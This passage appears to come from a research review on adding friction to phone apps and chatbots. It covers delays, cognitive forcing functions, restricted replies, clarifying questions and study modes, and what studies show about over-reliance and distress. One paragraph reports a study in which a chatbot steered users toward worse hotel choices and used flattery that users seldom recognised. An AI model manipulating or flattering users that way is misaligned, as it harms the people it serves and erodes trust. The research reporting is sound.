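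People typically stopped scrolling 7 seconds after the plain pop-up appeared, compared with 28 seconds after the vibrations began and 56 seconds after the first spots appeared. The pop-up's advantage over the vibrations was greater among people with low self-control. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that these people need a clear signal, and that subtle friction may fail those who need help most.

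The comparison favoured the pop-up in some ways. People notice a pop-up immediately but take time to feel gradual friction. Participants also earned £0.50 for each completed questionnaire, which appeared only when they stopped scrolling after an intervention. The pop-up may therefore have been the clearest sign that they could now earn money by stopping. This could help explain why it did so well when TikTok's own reminders seem to achieve so little.

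The spots' one advantage was that people who took a long time to stop still rated them fairly well, while ratings of the pop-up dropped sooner among those who had ignored it at first. But only people who stopped gave ratings, and a week is too short to show whether people get used to gradual friction and start ignoring it.

### From scrolling to seeking relief

The people in these studies were mostly willing participants. Users of one sec had sought out the app, usually because they wanted to control a habit. The Danish teenagers are a better test of whether friction works on people who were not looking for it, because the authority recruited them through schools and an online panel and gave them gift cards worth about €54. Their large reductions suggest that it can. However, they had still volunteered, and they knew that the experiment would end. If a chatbot company made every user wait,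 the delay would also affect people who had never agreed to it, and reactance would probably be stronger among them. This is one argument for letting users choose their own friction.

A more basic difference is what the person wants when interrupted. Someone who opens Instagram without thinking often has another goal, such as going to sleep, and the pop-up gives them a chance to act on it. The autistic person who typed a plea for help at a swimming pool had no such competing goal. They wanted to feel less overwhelmed and hoped the chatbot would help, so a wait would only have delayed that help.

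Friction on phones causes problems when one app serves several purposes. One user chose not to apply the friction app one sec to Snapchat because they needed to open it quickly to take photos. Another struggled with friction on Instagram because friends' messages arrived in the same app as the posts they were trying to avoid. The problem is especially severe for chatbots, because people use the same text box for idle questions, for work and for help in a panic. An obstacle before the chatbot opens affects all of these uses equally.

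The finding about exit options is also less welcome for chatbots. If friction works mainly by making it easy to leave, more effective friction leaves more people without what they came for. That is a success when a third of attempts to open Instagram end at the pop-up, but someone in distress who backs out of a chatbot still has the feeling that made them open it. If even a tenth of people in distress turned back, what they did next would matter a great deal. The exit button would have to lead somewhere useful, such as a friend's number or a crisis line, and none of these experiments tested that.

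Some people in the phone studies were probably seeking relief too. Meinhardt and colleagues cite research showing that people often scroll to cope with negative emotions or to procrastinate. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people stopped scrolling sooner after an interruption if they were at home and in a low mood. Scrolling often leaves people feeling worse, so they may have been glad of a reason to stop. People who find that a chatbot calms them have less reason to welcome an interruption, so the result may not apply to them.

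The phone evidence applies best to people who check a chatbot compulsively and wish they didn't. Someone who asks ChatGPT for the same reassurance ten times a day without becoming calmer is much like a user of the one sec app who keeps opening Instagram. A short wait with an easy way to cancel might well reduce the number of checks. But its effect on the anxiety behind them is doubtful, since wellbeing changed little in the phone trials.

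The most promising result for executive support is that planning helped teenagers with low self-control more than it helped others. But it helped them stop doing something. Having to set a slider before getting help adds another step for a person who already can't begin a task.

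## Does making people think first reduce over-reliance on AI advice?

Cognitive forcing functions are a form of friction that makes people think for themselves before they can see or accept an AI's answer. They can help people catch the AI's mistakes, but they can also lead people to reject good advice.

### An idea from medicine

Many misdiagnoses come from bias and from putting information together badly, rather than from a lack of knowledge, according to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Medical schools can teach doctors about these biases in advance, while a forcing function works as the doctor is deciding. It might be a checklist, a compulsory pause before the diagnosis, or a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative.

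The results in medicine are mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals learned about common thinking errors and ways to counter them. They then made fewer mistakes diagnosing bipolar disorder in children from written cases. But in another study, training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors.

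O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a mandatory checklist on doctors and medical students. They each solved ten online cases, each written to trigger a particular bias. After each case, half the participants worked through prompts that spelled SLOW, which asked whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite might be true and what the worst case would be. The checklist group got an average of 2.8 cases right and the other group 3.1, a difference that could easily be chance.

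The checklist group did not take significantly longer either, so they may have just clicked through the prompts. Yet doctors who tried the tool in separate interviews felt it made them more thoughtful and accurate. Only 76 of the 300 people who signed up gave usable answers, less than half the 168 the researchers had planned for, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

### The meal experiment

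Buçinca and colleagues applied forcing functions to AI advice. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but had fewer. People chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI, programmed to identify the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested swaps and explained them. The analysis covered 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online jobs.

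Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. One forcing design made people click a button to ask for the advice, another made them make their own choice before seeing it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. Other participants had no AI. The table shows how well people identified the high-carbohydrate ingredient.

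| | No AI | Advice with an ordinary explanation | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing people to think first more than tripled the share who found the right ingredient. This undid a little less than half of the damage from bad advice, but people still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. The results were weaker for the full task, which included choosing a good replacement. When the AI was wrong, 3% of answers were fully right with ordinary explanations and 9% with forcing, and forcing did not significantly reduce how often people followed the AI.

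Forcing did not improve overall accuracy, probably because people also rejected some good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with an ordinary explanation and 67% with forcing. At those rates, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. This threshold is rough, because it rests on small differences and people might treat a more reliable AI differently. But a more accurate chatbot leaves fewer mistakes for forcing to prevent and more good advice for people to reject. Forcing may still be worthwhile where following wrong advice does far more harm than rejecting good advice, as with the dose of a medicine.

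Forcing people to think first also assumes that their judgement is good enough to improve on the AI's. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) cites a trial in which a language model outperformed physicians, yet giving physicians access to the model did not improve their diagnostic reasoning. Those physicians might have done better if they had trusted it more.

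The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether a plain wait works as well as deciding first. Buçinca and colleagues expected the wait to help because people would use it to work out their own answer, then compare that with the AI's. That makes sense when people are judging a photograph of a meal, but someone waiting for a chatbot to help them calm down may have no answer to work out.

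### Making advice easier to check

Buçinca and colleagues use dual-process theory to explain over-reliance, arguing that people rarely analyse each suggestion and instead follow a rule of thumb about whether the AI is generally trustworthy. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue instead, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain by getting it right. If so, forcing people to think first works because just accepting the AI's answer then takes more effort, and designers could also reduce over-reliance by making answers easier to check.

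In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path to that exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could catch the mistake by following it.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). Solving a maze of that size from scratch is much harder than following a line. When the explanation was a written list of directions, such as "left, left, up", people over-relied as much as with no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the line turned blue after it broke through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

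People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. This result suggests that people check more when they have a reason to, and it is hard to explain if over-reliance is just an unthinking habit.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) comes closest to comparing forcing with easier checking, which Vasconcelos and colleagues did not do. It reports two experiments on partial explanations, which give some of the AI's reasoning and leave people to work out the rest, making them a mild forcing function. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. At least in these tasks, people caught more mistakes when the AI gave them more help with checking.

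This is encouraging for people who need low-effort access, because a chatbot could make its answers easier to check without making them harder to get. But the check has to expose mistakes, as the explanations in the maze experiments always did. A chatbot can give a convincing explanation for a false answer, and De Jong warns that the fluency of language models can make wrong answers seem credible. Someone asking when the last bus leaves can check a linked timetable in seconds, but a paragraph of reasoning about the bus service may only make a wrong time more persuasive.

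### Who benefits from forcing?

Buçinca and colleagues suspected that forcing would mostly help people who already like to think hard. They used a short questionnaire to split participants into high and low groups by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully right answers from 2% to 11% in the high group. In the low group, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that forcing could widen the gap between people who already do well at such tasks and people who do not.

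The evidence for this gap is weaker than it sounds. Both groups got significantly better at finding the high-carbohydrate ingredient when the AI was wrong, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. The researchers also tested each group separately, and a significant result in one group but not the other does not prove that the groups differ.

Later studies give some support to the idea. In the experiments on partial explanations, people with a high need for cognition benefited more from the AI's explanations. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a study of 1,000 students using ChatGPT, in which a general willingness to think mattered more than the wish to check a particular claim. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues found no clear effect of need for cognition in their hardest mazes, and an exploratory analysis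 of their medium mazes suggested that explanations helped people low in the trait more. Making AI advice easier to check may spread the benefit more evenly than forcing people to think first, but these results are too inconsistent to settle it.

In the meal experiment, people with a high need for cognition gained most from forcing, but they liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary explanations and trusted the AI's suggestions less. People with a low need for cognition rated both kinds of design about the same. A company that chose its designs by user ratings might therefore drop the ones that reduce over-reliance.

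None of these studies measured executive function, which is different from need for cognition. A person can enjoy thinking hard and still be unable to start a tax return. One finding that de Jong reports from the partial-explanation experiments may be more relevant to people who are stuck. Participants engaged with the forcing when they felt able to reason for themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. Someone who turns to a chatbot because they feel incapable of planning will therefore probably gain little from being made to plan first, quite apart from the extra effort it takes.

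### Questioning an AI's plan

Most of this work concerns single answers, but people who use chatbots for executive support often want a plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether forcing helps people judge plans. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or restructuring meeting minutes. For each task, an AI provided a plan and a draft based on it. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans: a wrong step, a missing necessary step or irrelevant steps.

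Participants rated how ready the AI's work was, did an exercise, then rated the work again and wrote feedback. One group chose a step in the plan and identified the assumptions behind it. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed" instead.

People who did the assumptions exercise accepted flawed work least often, and people who did the what-if exercise accepted it most often. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that questions about assumptions reduce over-reliance. But the only significant difference was between these two groups, so this comparison does not show that the assumptions exercise was better than no exercise.

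In a further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who did the assumptions exercise were reportedly less likely than the control group to give accurate feedback. But the same analysis also found that people gave more accurate feedback on flawed plans than on sound ones, while the raw scores show the opposite. The researchers may have mislabelled the result, and the analysis may actually have predicted mistakes. If so, it is good evidence that the assumptions exercise works. As it stands, the benefit over no exercise is uncertain.

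The exercises did not significantly increase the overall mental load that people reported, so a short, well-chosen question need not be tiring. Participants rated the combination of both exercises as the most helpful and the two single exercises about equally, but doing both did not reduce over-reliance any further. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried each exercise on its own, six preferred the assumptions exercise and four the what-if exercise. People's preferences were partly right, but as with the doctors' checklist, how helpful an exercise felt was a poor guide to whether it improved their judgement.

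An assumptions question could be useful in executive support. A chatbot's plan for someone's day may assume that they slept well and have the energy to go to the shops. If the chatbot asked whether this was true, the person might notice that the plan wouldn't work. However, Ghosh's participants were paid to review plans and never had to carry one out. For a person who can't get started, the question would be less of an obstacle if it came after the plan and was optional.

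Requiring a response can also fail to improve on a simple warning. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people talked to a chatbot that tried to steer them towards particular choices, such as a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings. People given no protection followed its steering in 71.7% of decisions. A dismissible warning shown at the relevant moment cut this to 53.7%. When people had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that requiring a reply made the warning less effective, but it gives designers no reason to require one.

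Almost all of these experiments lasted a single session. De Jong expects people to habituate here too, learning to answer a repeated prompt without thinking. He also says people might come to depend on the prompts. Someone who questions a chatbot's answers only when prompted has not learned to do it alone, and would lose that safeguard if they switched to a chatbot without the prompts.

### When there is no wrong answer

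These experiments mostly measure over-reliance by how often people agree with an AI that is wrong, so researchers need to know the right answer in advance and make sure the AI sometimes gets it wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether their findings apply to tasks with no correct answer.

Comforting someone is a clear example of such a task. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they feel worthless and that a friend has not replied for two days. The chatbot answers that friends get busy and that a late reply doesn't reflect on a person's worth. The friend may be angry, but someone who accepts this answer and calms down has not obviously made a mistake. If researchers counted agreement with the chatbot as over-reliance, a forcing function that left the person unconvinced and still upset would look like a success.

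A chatbot can tell a distressed person something plainly wrong, for instance that it is safe to double the dose of a medicine. The evidence on forcing people to think first applies better to such claims, though nobody in these experiments was trying to check an answer while panicking. Research on professional care offers little help either. When *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, a study of decision support in depression care, appeared, researchers had not yet explored how forcing affects psychiatric decisions.

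A chatbot can also do harm by agreeing with the person. In an exploratory analysis in *AI Watchdog*, people followed the chatbot's steering in 77% of decisions where it used flattery, and flagged the flattery as manipulation only 4% of the time. Such agreement is a problem for designs that make people decide first. In the meal experiment, the AI's suggestion did not depend on what the person had chosen, so disagreement could alert them to a mistake. But if someone first has to write that their friend must hate them, a chatbot that tends to agree with its users may confirm it.

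Executive support is easier to judge because people can see whether the task got done, but the usual measure of over-reliance can still mislead. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' tasks, the planted error was a set of irrelevant steps, and anyone who accepted the plan was counted as over-relying. The same scoring would count someone as over-relying if they accepted a cleaning plan with a pointless step, even if the plan got them off the sofa and they ended up with a clean kitchen.

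## What happens when friction is built into a chatbot's turns?

In most of the experiments on AI advice, researchers gave people one suggestion at a time and recorded whether they accepted it. Chatbot users instead ask for something, read the reply, ask again, and often paste the result into an email or an essay. Few studies have added friction to this back-and-forth, and Chen and Gero tested the most kinds of friction.

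### Six designs

The 73 earlier designs that Chen and Gero sorted came from 24 research papers, and many did not involve chatbots. One was a Facebook extension that asks people why they have opened the site. Another was a programming tutor that scrambles a correct program into blocks for students to put back in order. For each design, the researchers noted what it made people do that they normally would not have to. They used these notes to identify their three main types of friction, and they built two chatbot designs of each type.

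Two designs require more work from the user. Think Multiplier rejects any prompt shorter than 20 words and limits its reply to about half the length of the prompt, so the user always writes more than the chatbot. User Echo accepts a prompt of any length but makes users draft their own answer before it replies. It then comments on the draft and adds ideas.

Two others restrict access to the reply. Hold Reveal blurs the text unless the person holds down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys together, which takes both hands and makes copying impractical. Timer Lockout blocks copying and covers the text, which people can uncover for 15 seconds at a time by moving a slider.

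The last two change the reply itself. Less is More answers in a single sentence. Elenchus never answers and only asks Socratic questions, such as "Have you considered...?"

Twenty-four people aged 18 to 44 tried all six designs, as well as ordinary ChatGPT and writing with no chatbot. Each time, they wrote a paragraph of 50 to 80 words on a question such as whether nuclear power should meet future energy needs. They then rated how demanding the task was and how strongly they felt the paragraph was their own. At the end, they did 50 simple sums to clear their short-term memory, then wrote down as much as they could remember of each paragraph.

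| | Extra workload compared with ChatGPT (points) | Sense of ownership (1 to 5) | Share of own text recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT** | – | 2.0 | 38% |
| **User Echo** | 2.1 | 3.0 | 45% |
| **Hold Reveal** | 4.6 | 3.0 | 61% |
| **Less is More** | 4.6 | 3.4 | 59% |
| **Timer Lockout** | 5.7 | 3.2 | 67% |
| **Think Multiplier** | 5.7 | 3.9 | 61% |
| **Elenchus** | 5.6 | 4.3 | 78% |
| **Writing alone** | 3.4 | 4.7 | 88% |

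All six designs significantly increased workload, time and ownership compared with ChatGPT. Writing a paragraph took about 3 minutes with ChatGPT and 5 to 6.5 minutes with the designs, but only about 4.5 minutes alone.

People finished sooner, felt more ownership and remembered more with no chatbot than with any of the six. Only User Echo was less work than no chatbot. The chatbots may still have improved the paragraphs, which Chen and Gero did not grade. But for a person who can do a task unaided, a chatbot with friction may be worse than no chatbot.

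This comparison does not apply to people who can't get started. Chen and Gero chose topics that needed no research, and all 24 participants wrote a paragraph alone. Someone with task paralysis will realistically either use a chatbot, with or without friction, or leave the task unfinished.

### Where the effort goes

Chen and Gero conclude, largely from the interviews, that friction helps when the extra effort goes into the task and gets in the way when it goes into satisfying a rule or operating the interface. One participant liked how Elenchus suggested directions to think in. But with the two designs that hid the reply, the same participant was busy working out "how to deal with this sudden loss of info" instead of developing ideas. The participant also complained that Think Multiplier made them write 100 words to get 50 back.

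Elenchus was useful to people who had not yet decided what to argue, but it frustrated a participant who had an argument and wanted facts to support it. When Chen and Gero asked people to describe their ideal chatbot, many wanted one that could switch between asking questions and simply helping.

The memory results fit this conclusion less well. Timer Lockout improved recall more than any design except Elenchus, even though one participant said its only use would be to frustrate people and another called it a waste of time. User Echo made people form a view before they saw the chatbot's, which directed their effort towards the task, but it was the only design that did not significantly improve recall.

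A simpler explanation is that people remember what they have written themselves. Timer Lockout blocked copying, and one participant said, "I just wrote it myself." With User Echo, people drafted a few thoughts but could then paste in the chatbot's finished paragraph. Chen and Gero similarly suggest that one early contribution may not be enough to keep people involved. If this is right, a designer who wants people to remember their work could show them the chatbot's full response and just disable copying.

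In the other memory test, people had to pick a sentence they had written from four options, one of which was a paraphrase. About 63% chose correctly for the paragraph they wrote with ChatGPT. Only Less is More and Elenchus significantly improved on this, by 38 and 33 percentage points. Each person answered one question per design, so these gains represent nine and eight more correct answers. Both designs withhold finished paragraphs, which again suggests that memory depends on who does the writing.

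None of these is a measure of over-reliance. Chen and Gero did not plant wrong answers to see whether people caught them, or test whether people could write better alone a month later. Someone can feel that a paragraph is theirs, remember it well, and still open ChatGPT for the next one. Ownership matters most for a different problem, which some autistic users of ChatGPT described as losing their own voice. A design that keeps their words in the final text could be valuable to them even if they use the chatbot just as often.

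### Adapting and cheating

People changed how they worked to suit each design. With Less is More, they sent an average of six messages per paragraph, compared with two for ChatGPT. One person asked in turn for a thesis statement, a claim, an explanation, evidence and examples. This is a sensible way to plan an essay, and the one-sentence limit led them to it without instruction. With the designs that hid the reply, people asked for summaries short enough to take in before the text disappeared.

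Others bypassed the friction to use the chatbot as usual. Chen and Gero knew people might pad their prompts to reach Think Multiplier's 20-word minimum, so they made it reject repeated sentences. One participant added long strings of single letters, "a a a" and then "b b b". Another pasted the chatbot's earlier replies into new prompts. Both met the requirement within a few minutes of first seeing it, without doing any of the thinking it was meant to encourage.

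A gentler rule lets people submit a short prompt if they accept a delay or extra effort. The idea comes from *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), which found that people felt more ownership of AI-written stories when they had written longer prompts. The benefit levelled off once the prompt was at least three-quarters as long as the story. Joshi and Vogel (2025), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, tested two ways to encourage longer prompts. People who wrote fewer than 150 words had to either hold down the submit button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times, depending on the version. A 15-word prompt required 54 seconds or 203 movements.

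Twenty-nine people wrote prompts for short stories. The median prompt was 15 words long with a normal button, 35 with the held button and 49 with the slider. Ownership scores rose from 28 out of 100 with the normal button to 41 with the held button and 48 with the slider, and effort and frustration rose too. Everyone used the normal button first, so some of the increase may have come from practice.

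With each method, most people (16 of 29) wrote nothing more after they first tried to submit. A few of them had already written 150 words, but the rest just held the button or moved the slider, so the friction only delayed them.

In a second experiment with 30 new people, the chatbot also suggested ways to expand the prompt whenever someone stopped typing, such as by asking how the relationship between two characters influences the story. The median prompt grew to about 150 words with the held button or slider, but only to 19 with a normal button. The suggestions therefore seem to have worked only when people also had a reason to keep writing. They did not further increase ownership. Twenty-four people appreciated them, and one said they helped when they "started to feel a bit stuck".

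That last comment is relevant to executive support, because a small, specific question can be easier to answer than an empty text box. But these people were stuck partway through a story they had been paid to write. The question might help someone who has started describing their problem to a chatbot and got stuck. It would do less for someone who can't face opening the chatbot, and making that person hold a button for a minute would only discourage them.

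### Making people ask twice

Designers can also make people confirm that they want the AI's help. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 100 Americans 60 multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology. Participants could click a button to see which answer a language model would choose. Some then had to click a second button to confirm that they wanted to see it. They were shown a message with the number of questions out of ten that the model usually got right on that topic, and the number they were likely to get right without it.

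The researchers wanted this second button to appear only when people needed little help. Everyone first took a quiz with five questions per topic, and those in the friction group saw the button only for topics on which they had scored higher than the model. Of the 53 people in this group, 49 saw it for mathematics and 42 for foreign policy, but only 12 for computer science and none for biology.

People in the friction group looked at the model's answers significantly less often, and their accuracy barely changed. Collins and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in over-reliance. However, they measured how often people looked at an answer, not how often they accepted a wrong one. Some participants said they had clicked out of curiosity or to check an answer they had already worked out, and neither is really over-reliance. If people had been following a model that was less accurate than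 they were, looking at its answers less often should have improved their accuracy. It didn't clearly improve, which suggests that there may have been little over-reliance to reduce.

More surprisingly, people also looked less often at the model's answers on biology, where nobody saw the second button. Biology was the one topic on which nobody had beaten the model in the quiz, so people had the most to gain from its help there. Collins and colleagues suggest that the messages on other topics had made people trust the model less in general, or trust themselves more. People in the friction group did tend to rate the model lower and themselves higher. The experiment can't separate the effect of the extra click from that of the message.

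This spillover is a serious problem for general-purpose chatbots. Suppose a chatbot makes people confirm that they want its opinion on medicines. Someone who often sees this warning might conclude that the chatbot is unreliable and stop asking it to break their housework into steps. Nobody has tested that example, but in the experiment the effect spread between topics within a single session.

Friction can also have no clear effect. Malaguti, Karran and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Interaction Friction in Generative AI*, compared an ordinary chatbot with one that added a summary or a form. The additions did not significantly change how useful people found the chatbot, how much mental effort they reported or how well they did the task. Mild friction may therefore be harmless, but these results give designers no reason to add it.

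### Friction in the chatbot's own words

A chatbot can slow a conversation down without buttons or timers by asking what the person means, stating its assumptions, or pausing before it goes on. This friction is easy to mistake for good manners. Most of the designs above, such as a minimum prompt length, are mainly meant to make the person think, whereas a chatbot often asks a clarifying question because it lacks information.

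In *Better Slow than Sorry*, İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025) sorted these interruptions into five types: questions, stated assumptions, pauses, repetition, and unrequested details. They tested questions, assumptions and unrequested details in two simulated tasks, one booking things like hotels and restaurants and the other moving objects around a text-only home. A language model played the user in both.

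Booking succeeded 56% of the time without deliberate friction, about 60% when the system asked more questions, and 63% when it used all three types of friction. In the household task, questions raised success from 51% to 59%, but using all three types lowered it to 46%. İnan and colleagues think success fell because the system used up its limited number of steps by talking.

These results measure task success with simulated users, so they don't show how people react to friction. A language model playing a customer does not get bored, lose its train of thought or close the window. The household comparison also favoured questions, because the version without friction could not talk to the user. The tests left out pauses, so they don't show whether waiting helps. The only people who took part were ten engineering students, who labelled examples of friction in existing conversations and wrote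 their own.

A separate analysis found that language models estimated users' satisfaction more accurately when a conversation contained some types of friction. That is useful for a system that needs to understand its users, but it does not mean that friction made users more satisfied. İnan and colleagues warn that too many questions can frustrate people and drive them away.

The booking result probably carries over to some executive support. A plan for getting to a job interview is useless if the chatbot has the wrong time, and asking one question can prevent that. Comforting someone is different because there is usually no missing detail that would turn a wrong answer into a right one.

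#### When is a question worth asking?

Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs*, try to work out when a chatbot should interrupt. They propose training models to choose between answering, asking for clarification, checking a claim, redirecting the person and refusing. In their framework, asking is better than answering when

$$\lambda C < \eta \,(R_{\text{answer}} - R_{\text{ask}})$$

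*C* is the time and effort the question takes from the user. The two *R* terms are the expected risk of something going wrong later, one if the chatbot answers now and one if it asks first. The weights λ and η set how much the designer cares about the user's time and effort and about the risk, respectively. If someone asks for a birthday message, a misunderstanding does little harm, so the chatbot should just write it. If someone asks how much of a medicine to take, the chatbot should first find out which medicine and who it is for.

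Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy also distinguish between productive and unproductive friction, but they use the terms unusually. Productive friction is anything that reduces uncertainty, such as a question whose answer tells the chatbot what the person wants. Unproductive friction covers faults in the reply: misplaced confidence, contradictions, unsafe content, and silently deciding what an ambiguous request means. A pointless delay is neither and counts only as a drawback.

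This makes the framework a poor guide to friction meant to help people think. It is designed to reduce the chatbot's uncertainty. When Elenchus asked people whether they had considered another side of the argument, the benefit came from the thinking they did, even if their answers gave the chatbot no information it needed.

The formula has two further problems for people who need low-effort access. It bases the burden of a question only on the type of interruption, so it treats the same question as equally burdensome for everyone, but one more question may make an overwhelmed person give up. It also leaves out the immediate benefit of an answer, which the framework includes elsewhere. A person who is panicking may gain more from an adequate reply now than from a better one after three questions. Designers could fix both problems by estimating the burden for each person and including the value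 of a quick answer, but the chatbot would then have to know what state the person was in.

The paper sets out a theory and methods for training models, but it does not measure whether people are better off when a chatbot follows this rule.

#### Friction in everyday conversations

Chatbot conversations already contain a lot of friction that nobody designed. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations with the chatbot Claude from April and May 2026. To protect privacy, an automated tool from Anthropic, which makes Claude, labelled the conversations, and the researchers saw only the combined results. They counted anything that slowed a person's progress as friction, including misunderstandings and wrong answers, and found it in 49.7% of conversations.

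In 42% of the conversations with friction, a vague request and a misreading by Claude made each other worse. In another 19%, the friction came from the user alone, nearly always because the request was vague. Vague requests therefore played a part in about three-fifths of these conversations. This supports asking clarifying questions at the start, which might prevent longer confusion. But some people write vague requests because they can manage only a few words, and a clarifying question requires more work from them.

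Users tried to fix the problem in 79% of the conversations with friction. The friction led to clarification, refinement or learning in 82% of cases where they challenged Claude's reasoning and 80% of cases where they asked for something simpler. Rewording the same request worked less well.

Friction often turns out well, but this isn't evidence that chatbots should create more of it. The outcomes depend on what people were doing and how well they could say what was wrong. Someone who can point out a flaw in Claude's reasoning is already thinking clearly. The records also don't cover what people did after they closed the chat, so it is hard to identify anyone who gave up in frustration and never came back.

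The labels are uncertain too. For each category, the researchers hand-checked the model's labels on ten conversations from another dataset and adjusted their instructions until the labels matched their own on all ten. That is a small test for a judgement as subtle as whether a misunderstanding was productive. The study is good evidence that friction is common, but weaker evidence about when it helps. It can't show the effect of deliberately adding more, though any designed friction would add to what people already face in half of their conversations.

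### Study modes

The best-known friction in commercial chatbots is optional. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) announced a version of ChatGPT that takes people through problems step by step, asking questions, giving hints and checking whether they understand. Anthropic and Google have released similar modes for Claude and Gemini. These modes resemble Elenchus, except that they also explain things.

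Students can easily avoid study mode. If they ask for an answer outright, ChatGPT reminds them that they will learn more by working it out, but they can switch the mode off at any point in the conversation, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025). Parents can now set hours during which a teenager's new chats start in study mode, and some schools can require it. However, OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* explains that the parental schedule does not apply to existing chats. A teenager who wants a quick answer could therefore continue an old conversation.

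Sometimes people can get answers without switching study mode off. In *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026), a writer for the education website Edutopia asked it for help with an essay on whether social media is good for society. ChatGPT said it would not write the essay, but it then supplied a list of arguments and a thesis statement with blanks to fill in, and later rewrote the opening paragraph as an "example". This was one person's test, but *TeachLM* (2025) reports that in dozens of informal conversations, the learning modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also often gave away answers and failed to deal properly with confusion. The models have improved since then, but OpenAI still warns that study mode may answer directly.

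This happens because study mode is mostly a set of written instructions to the model. A blocked copy button works the same way every time, while a model instructed to hold back must decide at every turn how much help is too much. That flexibility is a weakness if the aim is to stop students from cheating, but it could benefit someone who is stuck, because the chatbot can give more help when its questions aren't working.

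#### Do people learn more with them?

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Some could use one of two versions of study mode, while the others used online resources such as Google and YouTube, without AI summaries. Students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience, where technical problems cut into study time, there was no clear difference.

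The trial's results are encouraging for AI tutoring, but they don't show whether the friction helped. The comparison group had no AI, so the gain in microeconomics could have come from ChatGPT's explanations, its questions or both. To find out whether friction helped, OpenAI would need to compare study mode with ordinary ChatGPT, then test both groups without ChatGPT. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the result.

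#### Do people use them?

The most detailed figures on use come from Khanmigo, a chatbot tutor from the education non-profit Khan Academy. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Assigned students used Khan Academy together with Khanmigo, which was set to coach them rather than give answers, in their daily remedial mathematics sessions.

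Of these students, 96% tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised. They used it in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, although it was one click away. Most of their messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts, so they rarely discussed the mathematics with it. Assigning students to Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised mathematics achievement by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, but practice on Khan Academy without AI produces similar gains.

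WSB-TV's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet* reports that Khan Academy founder Sal Khan acknowledged the chatbot was "a non-event" for many students. He compared it to walking into a classroom, sitting at the back and waiting for students to ask for help, which some will do but most won't. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants a tutor.

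Khanmigo did not offer an easier mode that gave answers, so the trial can't show whether students would have avoided friction if they had a choice. They may have disliked the coaching, or they may not have wanted any help. They were also children in compulsory lessons, whereas adults who use ChatGPT to plan their day have sought out support.

Even so, the result weakens the case for using an optional coaching mode to protect people from over-reliance. The students had time set aside, a task to do and a tutor already open on the screen, yet they seldom turned to it when they got something wrong. Someone who has trouble starting tasks would have to notice the problem, choose the more demanding mode and answer its questions before getting any help.

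## Can friction help someone who turns to a chatbot in distress?

Some psychological treatments deliberately delay relief, which is the best reason to think friction could help someone in distress. Suppose a student asks a chatbot ten times a night whether a headache means a brain tumour. Each answer calms the student for a while, and then the fear returns. If quick reassurance keeps the fear going, making reassurance harder to get might help.

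### Treatments that delay relief

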